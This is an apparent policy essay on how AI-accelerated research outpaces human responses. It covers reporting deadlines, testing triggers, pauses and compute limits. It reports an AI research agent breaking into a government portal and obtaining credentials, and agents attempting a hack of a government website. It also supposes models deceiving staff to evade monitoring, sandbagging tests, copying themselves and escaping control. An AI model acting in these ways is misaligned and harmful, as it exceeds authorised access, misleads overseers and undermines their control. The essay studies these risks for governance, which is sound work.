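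Of the five steps, noticing probably has the most to gain from AI. OpenAI found the breach after the Hugging Face incident, when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People can't read that many transcripts, but AI systems might be able to check each one as the agent works. The delay also varies a lot from case to case. In a letter to OpenAI, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) concludes from the companies' disclosures that the Hugging Face intrusion happened multiple days before OpenAI noticed it. That delay is much shorter than 54 days, but still long for an attack by software.

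Outsiders can sometimes notice warning signs too. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found evidence on the open web that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had attempted a simple hack of a US Department of Education website, which failed. Transluce could find this evidence only because the agents had left public traces.

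Disclosure is different. Writing the email probably wasn't what took OpenAI 29 days, since an AI system could have done it in seconds. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check.

Working out what the agent had done took longer than confirming that the portal had a weakness. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the Australian government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but by October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the agent had obtained some.

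Closing a website is also a much smaller response than changing the law. Australia set up a task force, and its government now has another argument for the AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027. If that legislation is the effective measure, the lag will be at least half a year and probably much longer.

### How much progress fits into a lag

A large law can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations applying only later. Between those dates, while AI progress was running at about 1x, OpenAI released ChatGPT and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal had hardly considered.

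The table below shows how much progress AI systems would make during lags about as long as those in the Medicare and AI Act cases, if the multiplier stayed constant.

| Response lag | At 1x | At 1.7x | At 10x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 3 months of progress | 5.1 months | 30 months |
| Three years | 3 years of progress | 5.1 years | 30 years |

At a 1.7x speedup, roughly AI's current contribution at Anthropic, a three-month lag allows about two more months of progress than it would at the normal pace, which worsens an existing problem without changing its nature. At 10x, the same lag allows two and a half years of progress, roughly as much as between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3.

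The 30 years in the last cell is probably an overestimate. Forethought estimates that software can improve by 6 to 16 years' worth of progress before it reaches its limits, so at 10x, AI companies might run out of software improvements before the legislature had finished. This isn't reassuring, because the law would then pass only after the explosion had ended.

The multiplier is also unlikely to stay constant. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, a three-month lag at the beginning covers about three months of progress. A lag of just over three months that begins after the fifth doubling covers the last four doublings, or 18 months of progress at the original pace. People who measured their response time early on would badly underestimate how much progress happens during the same delay later.

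Delay can make a response harder. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. Some corrections would be easy, but if a system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, people might find it very difficult to remove. A measure that would have worked in the first week may then fail in the twelfth, whatever the multiplier is.

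### Takeoff speed as time to respond

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the speed of AI progress with human response. He defines a takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

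Bostrom chose these categories because they allow different responses. Over decades, governments can try several approaches, train experts and set up new institutions. Over months or years, people can respond, but mostly through existing institutions. Over a few days, they would have hardly any time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on what they had already prepared.

Bostrom therefore measures takeoff in calendar time, regardless of how much research happens during it. Christiano instead defines takeoff by the growth of the world economy. An essay from the Global Priorities Project counts a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast, so a six-month takeoff would be fast in that essay but moderate in Bostrom's book.

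*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) compares the speed of AI with the speed of people. It suggests that people with enhanced abilities might keep up during much of a soft takeoff, and defines a hard takeoff as one too fast even for them. This is more useful than a fixed number of months, because a six-month takeoff is too short for a government that needs three years to pass a law but long enough for one that only has to activate an emergency plan.

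#### A century in a decade

Governments would have to respond to other new technologies as well as AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), argues that AI systems able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. (Solomonoff had imagined a century of progress in one year.) The paper uses a historical thought experiment to show how disruptive this would be.

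Nuclear weapons illustrate the difficulty. The United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 and tested the first hydrogen bomb a little over seven years later. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. If technology had developed ten times as fast, the hydrogen bomb would have arrived in under nine months. Diplomats would have had to finish the treaty in about two years and four months to have it ready at the same stage of technology. If they had still needed 23 years, the treaty would have applied to weapons 230 years more advanced than the first atomic bomb, measured at the historical pace of progress.

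Diplomats might have worked faster, though, if they had seen the danger growing so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish preparations that people can put off from those they can't. They recommend starting early on institutions for entirely new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. They also want more people to understand an intelligence explosion in advance, so that decision-makers need less time to learn about it when they have to act.

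### Safety research that has to happen in order

Researchers also have to learn how to make more capable AI systems safe, and that work may be hard to speed up. In 2022 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that much of this work has to happen in sequence. Researchers need the results of one stage before they know what to work on next, so they can't make up for lost years by hiring more people at the end.

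Soares used this against a common defence of research that advances both safety and capabilities. He argued that such research can do harm even if it helps safety more than capabilities, because it brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for the sequential work.

Suppose making a certain kind of AI system safe takes five consecutive one-year stages, and companies are five years from building it at the reference pace. If they speed up capabilities research to five times that pace by running many more AI researchers in parallel, the system arrives after one year, when the safety researchers have finished only the first stage. Doubling the safety team wouldn't let them start the second stage sooner.

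Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also speed up safety research. If AI systems that think five times as fast as people did the safety work, they might finish all five stages in the same year. This would work only if the stages consisted mostly of thinking, rather than waiting for harms to appear in use or for a more capable model to study. People would also need to trust the results, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved challenge.

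Soares's argument depends on safety research being more sequential than capabilities research. Otherwise the same limits would slow both, and safety research would not fall behind. Trammell's work gives some reason to expect such limits in capabilities research too. Ord still thinks AI would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Besides safety research, he mentions deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening, both of which depend on people talking to each other.

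Nobody has measured how sequential capabilities research or safety research is, so how much AI would speed up each remains a matter of judgment. But a company can make capabilities progress quickly even with AI researchers it can't trust, because it can check much of their work by testing whether the new model performs better. Safety researchers don't have an equally simple test.

### If adoption is slow

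*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, includes the optimistic argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs. One reason to expect this is that AI needs specialised computing facilities, which take years to build.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Companies and public services have to change how they work before they get much out of a new technology. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rearrange their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed even if research is fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If hospitals or power companies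 take ten years to rely on a new system, a tenfold speed-up in the laboratory won't cause ten times as much harm there.

This argument is strong for harms that depend on adoption, such as errors in medical treatment or the loss of jobs across the economy. The timing of these harms depends on how fast AI is deployed, and governments can slow deployment further by regulating how people use AI.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker for harms that don't depend on adoption. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal research system, and Services Australia had not bought it, installed it or agreed to its use. The harm was small. Still, AI companies use their newest systems in their own research first, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent those systems from acting outside the company.

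Slow adoption also delays the warnings that come from people using new systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers a case in which capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories while their use spreads slowly. Progress would have no immediate economic effects, and outside observers would see little of it until companies decided to deploy the new systems. By then, the systems might be several years of progress ahead of anything the public had used.

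Suppose research runs at 10 times its normal speed and a company keeps its newest systems to itself for a year. If it then releases them gradually, harm could spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and society could learn from the first cases. If the systems escape the company's control before release, there will have been no earlier harm to warn society. So whether slow adoption gives society time to respond depends on how much damage AI systems could do from inside the companies that build them.

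### Threats and defences

Chan and colleagues expect the balance between threats and responses to differ by field. In cybersecurity, both are largely digital. AI systems could find and repair weaknesses about as fast as other AI systems learn to exploit them, so a higher multiplier might leave defenders no worse off. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus replicates and spreads on its own, while people have to make, distribute and administer vaccines.

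Design may take up only a small part of the time needed to respond, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it in December, about eleven months later, and most people got their first dose after that. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Faster trials and factories could have saved months, but researchers would still have had to wait to see which trial participants fell ill.

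Threats can have slow physical steps too. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates how much intelligence helps an agent that has to test hypotheses. On a hard, noisy task, a superintelligent agent was 7.5 times as fast as a regular one, but only because the regular agent wasted so much time on unproductive hypotheses. The superintelligent agent still needed 13 steps, compared with 12 on an easier version. If each step were a month-long laboratory experiment, those 13 steps would take more than a year.

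Anyone who predicts a sudden physical threat from AI has to explain how the AI would get through the necessary experiments so quickly. The need for experiments makes it less likely that AI will soon produce entirely new weapons. It offers less protection against dangers that already exist in nature or in published research, because other people have already done many of the experiments. By the time a virus is spreading, the attacker has finished the slow steps, and defenders still have to complete most of theirs.

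Digital defences won't keep pace everywhere either. A company can have an AI system that repairs software within minutes, but Services Australia took almost 36 hours to find an email. Organisations that respond that slowly will fall behind attackers who use AI, even where defence could in principle be just as fast. Better tools and procedures could close much of this gap, whereas delays in vaccine trials are harder to reduce.

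### Does the slowest step set the response time?

It is tempting to conclude that the slowest indispensable step sets the response time. The Medicare case doesn't quite fit this. Noticing the breach was the slowest step, at 54 days, but the whole response took 97, because the steps mostly happened one after another:

$$54 + 29 + 14 = 97 \text{ days}$$

The last 14 days cover everything between OpenAI's email and the announcement. If AI had made noticing ten times as fast, the total would have fallen to

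$$5.4 + 29 + 14 \approx 48 \text{ days}$$

and disclosure would have become the slowest step. People would then have responded twice as fast. That would more than make up for a rise in the multiplier from 1x to 1.7x, since AI systems would make about 82 days of progress during the response instead of 97. At 10x they would make about 16 months of progress.

If AI speeds up research by a factor of $m$ and the human response by a factor of $s$, the amount of research progress made during the response changes by a factor of $m/s$. People fall further behind whenever $m$ is larger than $s$.

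A step that nothing can speed up limits $s$, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. If disclosure always took 29 days, people could respond at most about 3.3 times as fast as they did in the Medicare case, even if every other step took no time. At 10x, more than nine months of progress would still happen during those 29 days.

But disclosure doesn't have to take 29 days. People can complete a necessary step in much less time than they usually spend on it. OpenAI could have emailed the Australian government in August. Legislatures can also act much faster than they did on the AI Act. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it. The drawback was that members had very little time to scrutinise a law with sweeping powers. They probably wouldn't have accepted that without an emergency everyone could see, and a graph of rising test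 scores may not persuade them in the same way.

British officials could move so quickly partly because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Much of the necessary drafting happened before the warning, so it didn't add to the response lag. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments likewise keep emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, and that they learn to use AI safely in their own policy work. Since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, governments would have to start on many of them now and activate them when the evidence justifies it.

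A government with such a plan might only need to notice the danger, confirm it and give the order. With reliable monitoring, that could take days, and even at 10x, less than two months of progress would happen during a five-day response. Preparation helps least with dangers that nobody has foreseen. People tend to discover those when AI systems in use cause harm, and at 10x they would see only a tenth as many such harms for each year of progress.

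## Should safety rules count days or progress?

Rules for testing AI systems and reporting incidents need a trigger, which can be based on elapsed time, measured progress, or both. For example, a rule could require a test every six months, whenever effective compute has quadrupled, or at whichever of these comes first.

At a steady pace the choice hardly matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate it quadruples in about seven and a half months:

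$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 9} \approx 0.63 \text{ years}$$

The two tests would then come about equally often. When the multiplier changes, they don't:

| Pace of progress | Progress between six-monthly tests | Calendar time for effective compute to quadruple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5x | 3 months | 15 months |
| 1x | 6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.7x | 10 months | 4.5 months |
| 10x | 5 years | 23 days |

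A test triggered by progress avoids the five-year gap at 10x, but it misses dangers that grow while the model stays the same, such as attackers learning to get around its safeguards. It also requires measuring progress correctly. Under a whichever-comes-first rule, the calendar sets the interval at speedups below about 1.3x, and progress sets it at higher speedups.

Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in October 2024. It required comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Even this wording is ambiguous if research speeds up, because "six months" could mean calendar time or the amount of progress that used to take six months. If research runs 10 times faster, six calendar months would produce as many enhancements as five years at the old pace, while the enhancements that used to take six months would accumulate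 in 18 days.

The interval had previously been three months. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval partly because the shorter one led teams to test often rather than well. At 10x, the progress trigger would leave teams 23 days. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so tests that thorough would never catch up unless development paused for them.

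The consequence of a missed deadline therefore matters as much as the time allowed. A proposed US framework, which the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on in June, would have CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing, evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Faster research would weaken a rule like this, because CAISI would have to test more models in the same time. If developers had to wait for CAISI to finish, slow testing would delay releases.

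### Thresholds for dangerous acceleration

Some company policies also use the pace of progress as a trigger. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, models can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for progress to become twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely.

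Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores it to that pace. Some other definitions would count this as a doubling, but under the July version Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace hasn't changed. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has reached a doubling.

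The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings generational improvements at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace would bring before a model met the second condition. OpenAI could therefore use this condition to confirm an acceleration only after much of it had happened.

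*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that 5x is too permissive, that OpenAI judges its own compliance, and that nobody has defined a generational improvement. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching two months of full-time work would take about 3.6 more doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace.

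That threshold would be more concrete, but Ord doubts that time horizons are the right measure. A model's time horizon could become infinite if it made no mistakes on the kinds of task tested, even if it lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. METR would also need tasks that take people months, which are slow and expensive to calibrate.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses a similar pair of conditions: either AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, or it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The company's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

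Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. If progress were ten times faster, those seven months would bring almost six years' worth. The 30-day analysis would shorten the gap, but only after Anthropic had judged the new model significantly riskier.

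### Deadlines in law

Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are measured in calendar time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

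| Incident | Deadline | Progress by then at 1.7x | Progress by then at 10x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | under 2 days | 10 days |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 days | 20 days |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 5 days | 1 month |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 9 days | 7 weeks |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 26 days | 5 months |

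Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model has deceived its staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 requires the company to report this to officials by 16 March. In that time, AI research would advance by half a month at the reference pace and by five months at 10x. If the company finishes a new model after every six months' worth of progress, at 10x it would finish the next one on about 19 March. The deceptive model may have helped build it, and officials would have about three days to react.

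If research runs at 10x speed, the deadline would have to be 36 hours to allow only 15 days' worth of progress. Lawmakers could write a deadline that shrinks as the multiplier rises, but companies would then argue about the multiplier during an emergency. Requiring a brief first notice followed by a fuller report is simpler because it needs no estimate of the multiplier. A company can send one sentence quickly even if its investigation takes weeks.

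A company can announce a result quickly. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model, and it told the public a day later.

Shorter reporting deadlines don't help if nobody has noticed the incident, since the time allowed is counted from discovery. They also require a clear definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, it still had no settled definition of a reportable attack.

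Routine reports have the same problem as six-monthly tests. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. At 10x, developers would make thirty months of progress between summaries. Chan and colleagues also find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

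### Speed limits and pauses

Governments could limit progress directly instead of testing more often. Ord mentions limits on how much capability can increase per month, and pauses when AI systems reach certain levels. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider similar limits.

A limit on the speed of AI progress needs a scale to measure it. The score of Anthropic's best models on its capabilities index used to rise by about 15 points a year, so a limit of 30 points a year would allow twice the old pace, or 2.5 points a month. But if each score can be off by two points in either direction, a company that gained 2.5 points in a month might seem to have gained 6.5 or lost 1.5. The same error matters much less over a year. But if progress were ten times as fast as before, the company could use up its yearly allowance in about ten weeks, and the public would get what used to be two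 years of progress all at once.

The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. A limit of 10% a month on effective compute allows it to roughly triple each year. The same limit on an index that tracks the logarithm of effective compute allows a larger increase each month than the month before, because 10% of a higher score is more points.

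A pause after each new level is more robust. Suppose the levels are one year of reference-pace progress apart, and the company has to stop for three months at each. If research runs at $m$ between pauses, the average pace is

$$\frac{1}{1/m + 0.25}$$

which is 1.2x when $m$ is 1.7 and 2.9x when $m$ is 10. Even infinitely fast research would average only 4x, because each year has room for only four pauses. As in Amdahl's law, the step with a fixed duration limits the total. The drawback is that the rule also slows ordinary research, from 1x to 0.8x. The company could also prepare its next model during the pause, or skip several levels with one training run, so it would have to serve a separate pause for every level it passed.

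### Four ways to slow research

In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four options for domestic regulation:

- Pause work on better models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
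- Reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish.
- Let companies use only AI systems that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research.
- Set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors estimate for each company.

The nine-month rule counts days, but unlike a six-monthly test, it gets stricter as research speeds up. At 1x, the newest permitted model is nine months of progress behind the frontier. At a steady 10x, it would be seven and a half years of progress behind, which would make that pace hard to sustain.

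In the earlier example of a feedback loop, capability doubles with every year of effective research time, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. Without the rule, research speed reaches 10x after about 16 months and becomes infinite soon afterwards. The rule would delay 10x until about month 35, assuming that the older models keep research at 1x for the first nine months. It would also set a minimum generation time for the loop, so capability would stay finite at every date.

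The AI Futures Project points out that the rule has little effect unless research accelerates a lot, so people who doubt that will happen should not find it burdensome. The rule also reverses the usual order of deployment, because companies could release a new model to the public before using it for research. People would then have up to nine months to discover its dangers first. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and a company might label its research as something else.

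Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they slow research proportionally rather than capping its pace. If a limit cuts the speed of research to a quarter, a 4x pace becomes 1x, but a 40x pace only falls to 10x. The AI Futures Project sees this as a serious weakness because most of the extra time comes early, but people would need it most when AI systems are more capable.

The group thinks a limit on risk would be best if assessors could estimate risk well. In its example, going at full speed from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower that chance to 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group acknowledges that this is an extremely high risk to permit.

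The total risk allowed under a monthly limit also depends on how long the transition takes. Three companies that each used their full 1% a month would reach a combined risk of about 40% after 17 months and 67% after three years. If regulators slow the transition without lowering the monthly limit, they permit more total risk, so they would also need a limit for the whole transition.

### Measuring what companies do

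Most of these rules depend on information that only the companies have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some are fairly easy for a company to collect, such as how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work, how much of its research budget goes to computing, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Others, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert their work, require new tools.

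No single metric is enough. A company might spend a growing share of its budget on computing because AI systems are replacing researchers or because it is training larger models. Two metrics together can show more. If AI systems are making more of the important decisions and people are finding more defects in the systems' work, oversight is probably falling behind.

Since much of this information is commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry averages. But an average could hide the company that matters most. If one company of five runs at 10x and the others at 1x, the average is 2.8x. So regulators would need figures for each company, even if they published only the average.

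Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, particularly for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. This is a good metric because companies already know when their training runs start and finish. If the time between generations fell from six months to two, regulators would see it without agreeing on a capability scale. They would still need to know how much each generation had improved, and Ord warns that noisy measurements may not distinguish growth that is about to explode from growth that isn't.

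Companies also have reasons to make the numbers look better. If a high score led to tighter limits, a company might train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the same tasks and checking for hidden ability. The auditors would need access similar to an employee's. Chan and colleagues compare this to nuclear and bank regulation, in which inspectors work inside organisations or supervise them closely.

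### Rivals and the power to slow them

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive cited competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead or strong evidence that its competitors are equally careful. The commitment therefore applies least in a close race, when delay would hurt a company most.

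OpenAI also argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. Domestic regulation would solve this problem among American companies but not between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could slow down for a year at most without losing its lead. Part of China's progress comes from learning from American models, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

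For a longer delay, the AI Futures Project proposes an agreement between the United States and China, which in its scenario *AI 2040* delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan stops software progress while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could put all of that computing power into AI research, and the intelligence explosion would be much faster than if nobody had paused. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of danger, and that people might have learned to align AI systems by then. The second point depends on safety researchers using the extra years well. Limiting the growth of computing power would reduce the danger either way.

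Chan and colleagues warn that a government might also abuse a badly designed rule to slow research at every company except one it favoured. Such abuse is easiest under a limit on risk, because a biased assessor could defend almost any estimate as a judgment call. A fixed share of computing power is harder to abuse because the same number applies to every company and auditors can check it.

### Rules for an uncertain multiplier

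METR's plausible range for Anthropic runs from 1.3x to 3x, and estimates may get worse as research speeds up. The table shows what happens if progress is twice as fast as regulators think.

| Rule | What regulators must measure | If progress is twice as fast as they think |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every six months | The date | Twice as much progress passes between tests |
| Act when progress doubles | The multiplier | They act only once it has quadrupled |
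| Limit computing power for research | How companies use their chips | Research runs twice as fast as planned |
| Pause at each capability level | Capability | The pauses still cap the average pace |
| Use only nine-month-old models for research | Training dates and uses of AI | The permitted models are further behind the frontier |

The last two rules hold up best when the estimate is poor, because they force research to wait for a fixed number of days. Pauses still require regulators to measure capability, but not how quickly companies reached it. Short deadlines for a first notice and reports of generation times don't require a multiplier either. Whichever-comes-first tests are almost as robust, because the calendar still limits the time between tests if regulators miss some of the progress.

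A threshold such as 2x can still be useful if the rule specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear. Given METR's range, a company would not have to act under a rule that applies only once it is confident that progress has doubled, but it would under a rule that applies whenever it can't rule out a doubling. OpenAI used the second standard for cyber capabilities. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its research threshold. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

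The second standard produces more false alarms, so it suits light measures such as extra reporting better than a long pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues question how much automated research will speed up capabilities, and people who share their doubts would reasonably want stronger evidence before accepting a burdensome rule. But the AI Futures Project wants aggressive limits to start at about the time AI fully automates coding, and warns that AI systems may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees this has happened.

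Governments can reduce that delay by agreeing on the evidence and the response beforehand. They could also try the rules at low cost first. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a requirement that companies use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Regulators would find out whether their auditors can check compliance, and companies could fix problems with the rule before anyone needed it in an emergency.
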